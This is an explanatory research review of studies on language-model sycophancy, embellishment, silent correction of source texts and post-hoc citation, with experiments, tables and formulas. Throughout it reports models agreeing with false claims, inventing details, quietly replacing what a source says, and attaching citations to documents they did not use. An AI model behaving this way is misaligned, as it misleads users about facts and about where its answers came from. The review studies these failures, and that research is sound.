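Shapira and colleagues propose that sycophancy is a side effect of a useful ability, which they call in-context updating: changing an answer in response to information in the prompt. If so, a model that resists users' suggestions should also resist good evidence. They compared models on questions where the suggested answer was right half the time. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy may therefore partly reflect a general tendency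 not to change its answers. Instructions against sycophancy also reduced agreement with both users and reliable sources.

The researchers then looked for a common cause inside two small open models. In each, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to agreement with mistaken users. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and wordings, and their general abilities barely changed. They also became less willing to accept corrections from experts and reference works, although the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

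Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of someone else made little difference. A profile isn't normally evidence for the user's claim, so the increase looks like accommodation to a particular person. However, the researchers had written each message to suit the person in the matching profile, so the profile may also have made the claim sound better informed.

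### Agreement, praise and hallucination inside the model

A single drive to please would presumably produce both agreement and flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two are linked inside a model. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) over examples that showed the behaviour, then subtracted the average over examples that didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations as it runs, a technique called steering, makes the behaviour more common.

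Researchers steered models on three behaviours, which were agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise of the user. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards agreement with false claims changed its frequency by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the other two behaviours changed by about 1 point at most. The behaviours separated less cleanly in a smaller Llama model, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. The results suggest that agreeing and flattering can be separate habits in a model. Training for approval could have produced both, but removing the flattery won't necessarily remove the false agreement.

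The models' internal representations of agreement also differed depending on whether the claim was true or false. In the early layers, the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, even though the model's visible answer repeats what the user said in both cases.

This separation doesn't necessarily contradict Shapira and colleagues' finding that sycophancy and useful updating share weights, because the comparisons differ. A model has to change its answer to accept a correction, but not to agree with a true claim about something it already answers correctly. Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly used simple facts and sums that the model could answer correctly on its own. The model has no such answer to compare with a claim about M. Delorme, so the internal signal that separates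 true from false agreement may not help there.

*H-Neurons* (2025) comes closer to linking agreement with invention. The researchers identified neurons, the computing units of a network, whose activity predicted when a model would hallucinate. When they amplified that activity, the models became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text in the prompt, agree sycophantically and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply at the expense of accuracy. They trace the neurons to pretraining, before people have rated any answers. This fits the first half of Kalai and colleagues' argument better than an account based on approval alone.

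*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) later re-examined such neurons and confirmed that they predict hallucinations and that suppressing them as a group changes accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. It did not confirm that these particular neurons are special. The selection method picks a few representatives from larger groups that behave alike, and no neuron was selected on all three sets of questions. The signal therefore seems real but spread widely across the network.

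In the experiment, amplifying a signal of hallucination produced more agreement. This doesn't establish that agreeing with a user makes a model invent more, which is the direction that matters most for embellishment. A common cause could raise both without either causing the other.

### Documents that look official

A company record full of dates and quantities may be more persuasive than a casual remark, even if nobody has checked it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested the effect of such material with questions that have no knowable answer, such as whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. Twelve models could make a prediction, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal varied the panel of market data that came with the question and counted how often the models made a prediction.

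| Data in the prompt | Made a prediction (%) |
|---|---|
| A short panel with a few real figures | 24.5 |
| A full panel of real figures | 37.6 |
| A full panel with six false indicators | 38.3 |
| A full panel with every figure false | 36.8 |

The paper sometimes describes the first condition as having no panel, but according to its methods section, that condition included the price, the change over seven days and two trading indicators. The paper is therefore comparing a little data with a lot. In a separate experiment, models made a prediction 6.5% of the time when given a bare question without data and 54.0% of the time when given a full panel.

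False figures worked as well as real ones, but this is less alarming than it sounds. Aggarwal made the false panels internally consistent so that nothing in them would show they were false, and the real indicators were almost useless for predicting the price anyway. A careful reader would have declined to make a prediction from either panel. Appearance alone wasn't enough, since predictions fell to 3.5% when a full panel plainly belonged to a different asset.

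The averages also hide large differences between models. Three Claude models made a prediction in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and in 40.3% with a full panel, whether the full panel's data were real or wholly false. Three other models predicted almost every time regardless of the data, and four never did, although most of the output from one of those four was unreadable. Official-looking data clearly influenced some models, but the study doesn't support a claim about models in general.

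Most of the failures were avoidable. Telling models to decide first whether the question was answerable cut predictions from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced them only to 47.6%, so the content of the instruction mattered. The first instruction did not measurably worsen performance on questions that the data could answer, a check that the experiments with medical warnings lacked.

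Official appearance may be only one of the cues that a model uses to judge reliability. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, lookup tool results were among the most persuasive sources. Most models followed an answer nearly as often when the user only reported that a tool had returned it, so the official format added little beyond the idea that somebody had looked the answer up. Models may have accepted false advice in hospital discharge notes because of the official format itself or because the source seemed reliable. To test which explanation is right, researchers could put the same false sentence in a plain message and on a company letterhead, and give both the same stated record of accuracy.

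### Agreement by degrees

Multiple-choice tests record whether a model gives in, but a reply can also move part of the way. A model might call Delorme's role "certain", "likely" or "a family tradition", depending on how sure the user sounds. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure this kind of movement. They took 349 claims on a range of topics and had models write 32 messages about each, from sceptical to convinced, without adding new evidence. Two judge models estimated how probable each message made the claim sound (v), and did the same for the tested model's reply (c). For each claim, the researchers then fitted a line:

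log-odds(c) = a + b × log-odds(v)

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The slope b measures how much the reply changes when the user's apparent belief changes. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100, so a score of 0 means that the user's apparent belief has no effect on the reply on average.

Botas and colleagues calculated separate scores for messages that discuss a claim and messages that assign a task based on it. They limited the task score to cases where accuracy matters, such as when a doctor asserts that a patient is at no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. The table gives scores for six of the leading models as of August 2026.

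| Model | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Suppose GLM-5.2 gives a claim a 50% chance when the user seems neutral. If the user seems 90% sure, its estimate would rise to about 65% with a score of 28 and about 82% with a score of 70.

All 18 models in the study deferred more when they had a task to do. This result is relevant here because requests to expand a text are also tasks. None of the four explanations obviously predicts it, since messages with and without a task both express the user's belief, and neither adds evidence. One possibility is that a user who sets a task treats the claim as settled and wants a finished product, which doubts would seem to spoil. The reasoning about added details would then apply to doubts in reverse,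 because voicing a doubt would lower the model's rating, while a rater may never notice that a doubt was left out.

A model can voice a doubt and still do the task. In one example, a user asked for a health sign that included an exaggerated figure. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a figure that published research supports.

The exact scores call for some caution because the task scores were 6 to 34 points higher with one judge model than with the other, although the ranking of models hardly changed. A low score can also come from a model that never changes its answer, the same problem Shapira and colleagues found with Opus 5.

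### The step from agreement to invention

Updating on context is the best-supported explanation of agreement. It correctly predicts that models will give a professor's claim more weight than the user's, and that hiding the reply from the user will make little difference. Learned approval remains plausible as a habit left by training, to which raters contributed modestly, but not as an attempt to please whoever is reading. Official appearance strongly affects some models, probably in part by making a claim seem reliable. Rewarded guessing applies to a later stage, when the model has accepted that Delorme supplied the rivets and has to write something about him.

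Researchers have tested that later stage far less. Shapira and colleagues told models to return only the letter of an option, so the models had no opportunity to add anything. Aggarwal counted predictions, and Botas and colleagues measured support for claims that the user had already raised. The medical experiments with invented terms did count elaborations but did not vary who vouched for the term or how confidently.

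The gap matters because less agreement need not mean fewer inventions. The probability that a reply contains an invented detail is:

P(invents) = P(accepts) × P(invents | accepts) + P(doubts) × P(invents | doubts)

Most of the experiments on agreement concern P(accepts), the probability that a model accepts the user's claim. Suppose that a model invents details about Delorme in 80% of replies that accept his role and 10% of replies that doubt it. Cutting acceptance from 90% to 45% would then reduce inventions from 73% to about 42% of replies. But if the request to expand the note causes inventions in 80% of replies whether or not the model accepts his role, the same cut would not reduce them. The model could easily express doubt about the rivets and still place Delorme's works in Lille.

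Researchers could test whether a model's tendency to agree causes the additions by asking it to expand the same note with three different prompts. The user would assert that Delorme supplied the rivets in the first, ask whether he did in the second, and call the story doubtful in the third. Researchers would need to keep the replies equally long, since a longer reply has more room for invention, and count the unsupported details about Delorme in each. If the counts were about the same, the request for more text would be the main cause of the additions, and training a model to agree less would do little to prevent them.

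## Telling what a model read from what it remembered

If a user asks a model to check a note that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889, and the model gives the same year, the reply doesn't show whether the model copied the year from the note or recalled it from training. The difference matters because the year is evidence that the note is right only if the model recalled it.

In a simple version of the problem, the model follows the source text with probability w and otherwise follows its memory. If the source text gives a date as 1887 and the training data give it as 1889, the share of replies with 1887 is an estimate of w. If both give 1889, every reply will have 1889 whatever the value of w. Statisticians call w unidentified in this case, because no amount of such data is enough to estimate it.

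Researchers distinguish what a model read from what it remembered by giving it text that contradicts its memory, writing documents about things no model has encountered, or examining what happens inside the network.

### Passages that contradict memory

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, tested 18 chat models from 2024 or earlier on about 4,900 questions. Each question came with one of three kinds of passage:

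- In an unanswerable passage, a language model has removed the evidence for the answer. One passage gives figures on commuting in Dallas for 2015, but the question asks about 2009.
- An inconsistent passage joins two documents that support different answers. In one example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other.
- A counterfactual passage argues for a false answer to a school science question, for instance that wood is magnetic.

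All the prompts told models to use only the passage. For the first two kinds, they also told models to answer "unknown" or "conflict" where appropriate.

The counterfactual passages come closest to measuring w. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage, so it could clearly recall the facts. When a passage supported a false answer, GPT-4o gave that answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample of the questions, so the passages were clear enough. The other 52.5% of GPT-4o's answers can't all be counted as recall, because the questions had three to five options and the score doesn't separate the true answer from other mistakes.

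Models scored 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower on the unanswerable passages than on the originals. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium fell the most, from 75.8% to 7.4%. Since the evidence was gone, any answers the models gave must have come from memory, invention or a misreading of the remaining text, and the test can't show which.

Ming and colleagues also found that warnings can lower accuracy when the passages are ordinary and consistent, an effect the medical experiments did not show. Adding the instruction about conflicts to such prompts reduced average accuracy from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

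Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that tests based on contradictions mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolved the conflict. If a model reads that wood is magnetic, compares this with what it learned and rejects it, the model has used both sources. Shapira and colleagues' experiments showed that the model's choice also depends on how trustworthy the passage seems. So the value of w in a conflict may not apply to the ordinary case where the note and the model's memory agree.

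### Silent corrections

A teacher asks a model to summarize a student's essay, which describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. The summary describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, which is true but isn't what the student wrote. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce the term "harmful factuality hallucination", in which a model replaces a false statement in the source text with a true one.

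Researchers replaced names, places and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones. In one version, a program chose a word whose numerical representation was close to the original's. In the other, GPT-4o chose a similar entity, such as Isaac Newton in place of Albert Einstein. Eight models then summarized or rephrased the texts. An output counted as a silent correction if it contained the original name but not the false one.

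The published rates look low because a summary leaves out most of the names in a text. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, therefore includes only the altered names that appeared in the summary, in either their true or their false form. Both columns are for the names the program chose.

| Model | Silently corrected, of all altered names (%) | Silently corrected, of those in the summary (%) |
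|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 32 |
| o1 | 3.9 | 25 |
| Llama 8B | 4.8 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 19 |
| Llama 3B | 2.8 | 13 |
| Llama 1B | 1.9 | 6 |

Larger models generally made more silent corrections, probably because they have learned more facts that could contradict the text. However, o4-mini, whose name suggests a smaller model, corrected more than o1, and the three Llama models hardly differed when GPT-4o chose the replacements. With those replacements, the rates in the last column would be only 5 to 14%. Models also corrected names when they answered questions. Given the true name and the text's false one as options, GPT-4.1 chose the false one 64% of the time and Llama 3B 83%, again with GPT-4o's replacements.

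Li and colleagues report that when GPT-4o summarized texts, it corrected 11.8% of altered names in the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% in the last. Most of this gap arises because summaries rarely mention names from the end. When GPT-4o rephrased the texts, the rates were much closer, at 18.0% and 13.7%.

Some of the corrections may have come from the text rather than from memory. The paper is unclear about whether the researchers changed every mention of a name or only the first. If later mentions kept the true name, a model could have read it there. When the researchers excluded names that occurred more than once, the share of silent corrections fell from 11% to 7% among the names from the first quarter that appeared in GPT-4o's summaries.

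Adding the instruction "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" roughly halved silent corrections in summaries by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. FaithEval's prompts contained a similar instruction, but GPT-4o still failed to give the passage's answer more than half the time. Developers can also train models on counterfactual passages to teach them to follow the text.

Following the text without comment isn't ideal either. Suppose the note about the tower gives 1887 as the year of completion and the user asks for a summary. Repeating 1887 would be faithful to the note but would pass on an error. If the model silently corrects the date to 1889, it misreports the note and hides the mistake from the user, who needs to know about it because a family history that gets such a famous date wrong is also less trustworthy about M. Delorme. The best reply would report the note's date and flag the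 error: "The note gives 1887, but the tower was finished in 1889."

Such replies were rare in the experiment. When the researchers altered names throughout the text, the summaries included both the true and the false name for at most 1.6% of the altered names. Some of those summaries treated the two names as different people who had both taken part in an event, so they weren't flagging an error. Common scoring methods can also penalize a good flag. For example, a strict grounding check would fail the statement that the tower was finished in 1889, because the note doesn't support it.

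### Documents about imaginary events

If a document describes events that never happened, a model has no memory of them. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a company whose staff wrote 17,954 such documents of about 1,000 words each, on topics such as local politics, folklore and cybersecurity. Other workers wrote five questions for each document. Because these workers saw only a summary, about a fifth of the questions had no answer in the full text.

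The researchers tested 18 models on the first fifth of RepLiQA and compared the results with TriviaQA, an older set of questions about real topics. They also tested some of the models without the documents. On TriviaQA, these models did about as well without the documents as with them, and the GPT models did slightly better. On RepLiQA, they did poorly without the documents, which confirms that memory was little help. With documents, models scored higher on TriviaQA than on RepLiQA, and Cohere's Command R+ scored only half as high on RepLiQA.

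RepLiQA is now mainly of historical interest because newer models may have trained on all of its documents. The researchers released the documents in stages to keep them out of training data for as long as possible, but the last part came out in June 2025. Programs that generate a new fictional world for each test, as Roig's and Eliav's do, avoid this problem.

The comparison with TriviaQA is also imperfect because the two collections contain different documents and questions, so RepLiQA may simply be harder. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to another benchmark, CofCa. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model may fail on unfamiliar material because the task is too difficult or because it lacks background knowledge that it usually relies on.

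Both teams separate what a model read from what it remembered by giving models two versions of the same material. Gu and colleagues built one set of documents with real names and another with invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The difference in scores measures the advantage of knowing the real names. Giving models the relevant documents reduced this advantage but didn't eliminate it.

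Tighidet and colleagues used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions about each. They made ten fictional versions of each introduction by replacing names, dates and numbers, but kept the order of events and made sure totals still added up. All nine models did worse on the fictional versions when a question required reasoning and the replacements changed its answer. The largest drop for any model and type of question was 15.7 percentage points. Even when the text stated the answer outright, scores for three of the smaller models fell by 6 to 9 points.

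When models got a fictional question wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so memory seems to help with reading in ways other than supplying the answer. For example, remembered facts about the Apollo programme may help a model follow who did what and when. Part of the drop could also come from the invented names, which are unusual strings of letters that may be harder for a model to process.

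Fictional documents show how well a model can work from a text alone, but not what it does with a text whose subject is covered in its training data. A version of the note with an invented tower would show whether the model can copy a year, but not whether it gets 1889 from the note or from its training data when the note is about the Eiffel Tower.

### Parts of the network that copy and recall

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the source of an answer inside the network. The method relies on the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer has many layers, and each layer uses two kinds of component to update a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and some, called copying heads, mainly carry earlier content forward. Feed-forward networks process each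 token's vector separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of what the model learned in training.

ReDeEP calculates a score for each kind of component as the model writes:

1. For a copying head, it finds the 10% of tokens in the source text to which the head gives the most weight. It averages their final vectors and measures how similar the result is to the vector of the token that the model is processing. This is the external context score.
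2. For a feed-forward network in a late layer, it translates the vector into a prediction of the next word, both before and after the network has acted. The difference between the two predictions is the parametric knowledge score.
3. It averages the scores over the whole answer and combines them:

hallucination score = α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)

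The positive weights α and β come from fitting the formula to answers that people have labelled. If the model adds the tower's 2.5 million rivets to a summary of the note, the context score should be low and the knowledge score high.

In a small Llama 2 model, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for sound answers than for hallucinated ones. The researchers then disturbed the copying heads and strengthened the late feed-forward networks. These changes affected the probability the model assigned to sound answers more than similar changes to other components did, so these heads and networks probably influence hallucination rather than merely correlate with it.

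Researchers usually score such detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On RAGTruth, a set of answers that people checked against source texts, ReDeEP reached 0.75 for the small Llama 2 model and 0.82 for a larger one. The best competing methods reached 0.73 and 0.81, so separating what the model read from what it remembered improved detection only slightly.

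Sun and colleagues describe the scores as intuitive proxies that may not be exact. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that nobody had checked whether the scores measure the use of context and memory. To measure the use of context, they replace the source text with random documents and see how much the model's next-word predictions change. Studies of citations similarly remove or alter a cited passage. For memory, *LUMINA* measures how late in the model's layers the final prediction emerges. Both measures behaved as expected in basic checks. For example, the context measure was higher when the model had documents than when it had none.

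The table compares both methods with a much simpler one that measures only the model's uncertainty about its words. The values are AUCs from Yeh and colleagues. HalluRAG is a second collection of labelled answers.

| Model and collection | Uncertainty only | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, RAGTruth | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
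| Llama 2 7B, HalluRAG | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 13B, HalluRAG | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, HalluRAG | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

LUMINA beats ReDeEP by a wide margin on HalluRAG, but the uncertainty measure alone scored an AUC above 0.9 there for two of the three models. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a method has separated what a model read from what it remembered. *FACTUM* (2026) also argues that the technique ReDeEP uses to translate vectors into words is unreliable, and LUMINA uses the same technique to measure memory.

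In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated scores like ReDeEP's in a very small open model and used them to predict hallucinations in GPT-4.1-mini's answers. This is useful because outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of closed models. But the small model's activity can only show that a sentence fits the document badly, not which source GPT-4.1-mini used.

### Probes for the source of an answer

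A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. To train one to detect the source of an answer, they need examples whose source they know. For earlier probes, researchers got these examples from prompts that contradict the model's memory, using a labelling scheme that *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) describes. For example, a prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy and then asks which country Paris is the capital of. The answer "Italy" is labelled as context, "France" as memory, and anything else as undefined.

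Brink and colleagues avoided contradictions by making sure that a model had only one source for each name. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could supply each one without the passage. They removed the names it could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the rest, so that it had to read them. They then trained probes on the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

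On new passages, the best probes reached an F1 score of about 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the text of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.67, so wording alone explains little of the result. A simpler version of the probe was 92 to 99% accurate on two other sets of questions. On contradictory prompts, it scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe, even though its training included no contradictions.

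The probe did worse when the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context. Its score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, close to chance. The probes had apparently learned, in part, to detect whether the answer appeared in the passage.

This makes another result hard to interpret. When the passage and the model's memory could each supply the answer, as with the note and 1889, the probe labelled 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually rely on the text when they have both sources. They may be right, but nobody knows the correct labels for these answers, and a probe that partly detects whether the answer is in the passage would give the same result.

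A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the source, not that the model uses it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a powerful probe can learn a calculation that the model never performs. Probes may also add less than they seem to. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in ordinary text generation, ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Brink and colleagues' comparison with a text-only classifier guards against part of this problem, but that classifier saw only the passages, not the answers.

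Each model also needs its own probe, and the method works best when the answer is a single name. In a paragraph about a company's history, it is not obvious where to apply the probe.

### Details with more than one origin

In the sentence "Delorme's works supplied all 2.5 million rivets", a perfect probe might label "Delorme" as context and "2.5 million" as memory. Both labels would be right, but neither would show that the model invented the connection between Delorme and the number. A single label for the whole sentence wouldn't help either, because neither "context" nor "memory" would be correct.

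An invented detail causes a similar problem. Brink and colleagues' probe has only two labels, so it would have to assign the works in Lille to the note or to training. The older scheme has a third label, but it covers every answer that matches neither source, including misreadings and failed attempts at recall. To identify inventions, researchers would need examples of details that a model is known to have made up. These are hard to collect because a detail with no apparent source might come from a training document that nobody has checked.

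## Whether a cited document was actually used

Many chatbots and search tools put a citation after each sentence, but the citation doesn't prove that the sentence came from the cited document. A model can write a sentence from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree with it. The usual measures of citation quality give that sentence the same score as one actually drawn from the document.

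### Citation recall and precision

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 annotators check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Each of these search tools received 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The annotators applied Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test to each sentence and the web pages it cited. This gave two measures:

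citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Almost every statement about the world needed support, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". A cited page that supported only part of a sentence counted towards precision if the cited pages together supported the whole sentence and no single page did.

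Suppose a reply about the Eiffel Tower cites page A, which gives the completion date and the number of rivets, and page B, which describes the ironworks at Pompey.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Pages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The tower was finished in 1889. | A and B | A |
| It has 2.5 million rivets. | A | A |
| Delorme's works supplied them. | B | None |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Two of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 50%. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57. A tool that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

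On average, the four tools had a recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5%. Recall ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for perplexity.ai. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, but annotators rated its answers the least useful. They rated YouChat's answers the most useful, although it had the lowest precision. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that copying closely from a web page produces well-supported sentences that may not answer the question. Four tools are too few to establish a general trade-off between precision and usefulness.

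*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. An entailment model checks whether the passages a sentence cites together support it. If they do, the sentence gets a recall of 1, and otherwise 0. A citation gets a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the cited passage either supports the sentence alone or is needed for the other cited passages to support it.

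The version of ChatGPT available then had a recall of 73.6% on factual questions and 51.1% on explanation requests from a Reddit forum. The automatic verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Nine later studies reused ALCE, more than any other benchmark in its field, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025). Newer tools cite more accurately. In a different test, quoted in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

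### Correct citations attached afterwards

An experiment in ALCE shows that these scores don't measure whether a cited passage was used. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the factual questions without any passages. A program then searched for the passage most similar to each sentence and cited it. The answers were almost as accurate as those written with passages (38.3% against 40.4% of the expected facts). Citation recall was much lower, at 26.7%, but about a quarter of the sentences still got full marks for a passage the model had never seen.

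Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe the same problem in models that do see the passages. A user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation, which could have come about in three ways:

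- The model read the answer in the first document and cites it. The citation is correct, and it is also faithful, because the model relied on the document.
- The model already knew the answer and cites the first document because it agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful.
- The model already knew the answer and cites the second document because it contains the word "Berlin". The citation is neither correct nor faithful.

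The first two replies are identical, so comparing the sentence with the document can't tell them apart. Wallat and colleagues call the practice in the other two cases post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to other documents shouldn't move it as long as the answer stays the same, and researchers can test this.

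### The planting probe

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, use a version of this test that is easy to follow in one of their examples:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it names Heath Ledger and cites a passage about him.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from that sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage that the answer didn't cite. Here it is the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
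3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in place.
4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and records whether it cites the altered passage.

In this case the answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, even though the passage about Ledger was still available. Only the four copied words connected the cartoon to the claim.

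Wallat and colleagues first ran such a probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere developed and trained to answer from documents. They used Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, and planted short phrases from the model's answers in three kinds of document. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else. The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness comes from the second figure.

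### The missing control

A raw rate of this kind includes citations that the model would have made anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate in a control condition, in which the planted words are absent:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The attributable rate is the change in citations that planting the words caused. The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on Natural Questions and three other collections, including RAGTruth, which uses web text instead of Wikipedia.

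| Altered passage | What counts as citing it | Collection | Planted | Control | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cited before | A citation on the matching sentence | Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Not cited before | A citation on the matching sentence | RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | +2.9 |
| Cited for another sentence | A citation anywhere in the answer | Natural Questions | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
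| Cited for another sentence | A citation on the matching sentence | Natural Questions | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

In the first row, 52 / 371 is 14.0% and the control rate is zero, so the attributable rate is also 14.0 points. The control rate is zero because the program chose a passage that the model's first answer didn't cite, and the model repeats that answer in the control. Without the four words, it gets the same text as the first time, and since it always picks the most probable next token, it writes the same answer.

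The counting method in the third row can't detect post-rationalization. The program picked passages that the first answer already cited somewhere, so the control rate is 69 / 69, or 100%, and the difference could never be positive. After planting, 58 of 69 answers, or 84.1%, cited the altered passage and eleven had stopped citing it, so the difference is 84.1 − 100 = −15.9 percentage points. The raw rate of 84.1% is misleading on its own because it looks like very frequent post-rationalization. Counting only citations on the matching sentence, as in the last row, gives a result close to that for uncited passages.

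The rates for the other two collections, QAMPARI and HAGRID, were 9.1% and 14.8%. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the results from Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one citation in seven, though the total for the three collections, 145 of 1,123, is closer to one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan can't explain why the rate for RAGTruth is so much lower, but its answers are longer and come from a different kind of text. A rate from one collection is therefore a poor guide to how a model cites in general.

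The experiments lacked a control that appended four unrelated words to the uncited passages, so some citations may have moved simply because the text changed. A third version of the experiment makes this unlikely to explain much. It replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question, with or without the planted words. Across the models tested, only 17 of 7,625 sentences cited the replacement passage when it lacked the planted words. Adding those words raised the Qwen model's rate on Natural Questions from 0 to 10.8%.

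Differences in counting and citation format, as well as the different model, may help explain the gap between 14% and the earlier 57% on the same collection. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the planted phrase reappeared, which happened 63 to 70% of the time, so their 57% would be roughly 36 to 40% of all cases. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one phrase, so it could cite the altered document alongside the real source. The later study allowed only one citation per sentence, so a model could cite the altered document only in place of the real source.

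### What a moved citation means

When the model switched its citation to the cartoon, it may still have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him, which was there both times. The probe tests how a model chooses its citation, not where it got the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which examined the internal mechanics of citing, found that a model can choose a citation by a rule of thumb, in parallel with producing the answer.

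A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the source either. A model that can name the Joker actor without the source might cite the Ledger passage both times because it is the best match. The 14% estimate of post-rationalization would then be too low.

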